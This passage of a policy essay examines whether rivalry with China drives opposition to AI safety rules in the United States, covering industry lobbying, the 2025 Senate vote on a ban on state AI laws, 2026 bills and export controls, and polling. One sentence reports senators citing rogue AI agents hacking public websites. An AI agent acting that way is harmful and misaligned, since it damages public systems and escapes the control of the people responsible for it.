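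The council cited foreign competition first to oppose rules that might slow American companies, and then to oppose a rule meant to slow Chinese ones. Both times it asked for fewer duties on its members. One would expect this pattern if the council chose its positions to serve its members' commercial interests and used the rivalry to justify them. The pattern doesn't prove bad faith, because foreign customers might really avoid chips that report their location, and Huawei would then gain.

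Anthropic did not join the campaign. In February 2026 Dario Amodei lobbied senators of both parties for tighter limits on chip sales to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Those limits hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so this too served his company's interest. His support for mandatory tests of Anthropic's own models is harder to explain by self-interest, unless Sacks is right that Amodei hopes to burden smaller rivals.

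The people who expose these interests also have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is concerned about catastrophic risk and has close links with Anthropic. That is a reason to check Transformer's account of the lobbying, but it doesn't refute the account, just as Huang's sales figures don't refute his arguments.

### The vote on state AI laws

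The best test of the argument's power came in the summer of 2025. The House had passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's budget bill. To satisfy Senate rules, Cruz turned the ban into a funding condition, under which states could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they refrained from regulating AI. *ICYMI*, a press release from Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, said the measure would help America beat China by sparing companies conflicting laws. Lutnick called it necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, also defended it as part of a race with China.

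Some of the Senate's harshest critics of China were not persuaded. The Texas Tribune named Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee among the Republicans most opposed to the measure, along with Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Hawley had introduced a bill that January to cut off most American cooperation with China on AI. Blackburn negotiated with Cruz over a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and the use of people's names and likenesses, then withdrew her support. She said the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

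On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the measure was doomed once the deal with Blackburn collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn and many state officials were mainly defending laws on deepfakes, children and discrimination, so the vote was not about catastrophic risk. But the senators had heard the argument that state laws would help China win, and it did not persuade enough of them to save the ban.

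Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. Trump then issued the executive order of December 2025, which, according to Kraus (2026) in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, tells federal agencies to act against state laws that "threaten to stymie innovation". An order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect a few weeks later. Kraus also points out that some measures to strengthen America against China, such as Cotton's bill, add rules.

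California's earlier bill is a less clear case. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 despite the warnings about China, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He did not mention China. The campaign may still have influenced him, since a governor doesn't have to name everyone who lobbied him.

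### What happened in 2026

By September 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their federal bill to create a government programme for assessing advanced AI systems. They wrote that rogue AI agents hacking public websites had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley's position counts against the view that fear of China naturally leads to opposing safety rules.

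House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before a recess that lasted until after the November elections. In the post calling the danger a hoax, Trump wrote that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". Less than two weeks later, Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

It is hard to say whether the China argument stopped Hawley's bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Solender notes that Congress has seldom passed major bipartisan legislation in recent years, so this one might well have stalled even if China had no AI industry. Those who argue for doing nothing can also succeed without a majority.

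Congress was more willing to act when China was a reason for more regulation. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let three export-control bills join the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the bills needed from a legislator, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Much of the industry had lobbied against the bills, so the companies that encouraged Washington to fear China could not control how legislators responded.

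### What voters say

Polls give politicians little reason to think voters like the argument, though they might use it because they believe voters do. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, asked roughly 3,100 American adults to choose between two policies. Eighty percent chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent chose to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to favor keeping the rules (79 percent compared with 88 percent).

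The question did not mention China, though, and it combined AI safety with data security, which people may want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, asked about the choice more directly in a mid-2024 poll that TIME reported. Half of the voters wanted the United States to use its lead, through safety restrictions and tough testing, to keep any country from building a dangerously powerful system. Another 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get decisively ahead of China. This wording favors caution because it suggests that American safety rules could also hold China back, which defenders of the China argument deny.

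An autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, found similar caution. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or ever, while five percent wanted it as quickly as possible. This question didn't mention China either. None of the three polls tested whether people would still want a safety rule if it meant losing the lead, so a politician could reasonably doubt that the majorities would hold up in a campaign about Chinese dominance.

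An experiment can test the effect of such a campaign better than a poll can. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in June 2018 as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told everyone that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some read a short article urging the United States to stay ahead, while others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The participants rated two statements, one for investing more in military AI and one for cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

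On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and military investment, and many saw no conflict between them. Those who had read about the danger of war agreed more with cooperation than with military investment. So the way a speaker describes the race can affect what people want done about it. But Zhang and Dafoe asked about weapons, not safety rules, and they did so years before most people had used a chatbot.

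No published experiment appears to have tested whether competition with China is a real reason officials or legislators oppose AI safety rules. A researcher could ask congressional staff about a compulsory two-week test for frontier models, telling some of them that China would not require it and others that China had adopted the same test. Much higher support among those told that China had adopted the test would suggest that competition with China is a real reason for opposing the rule.
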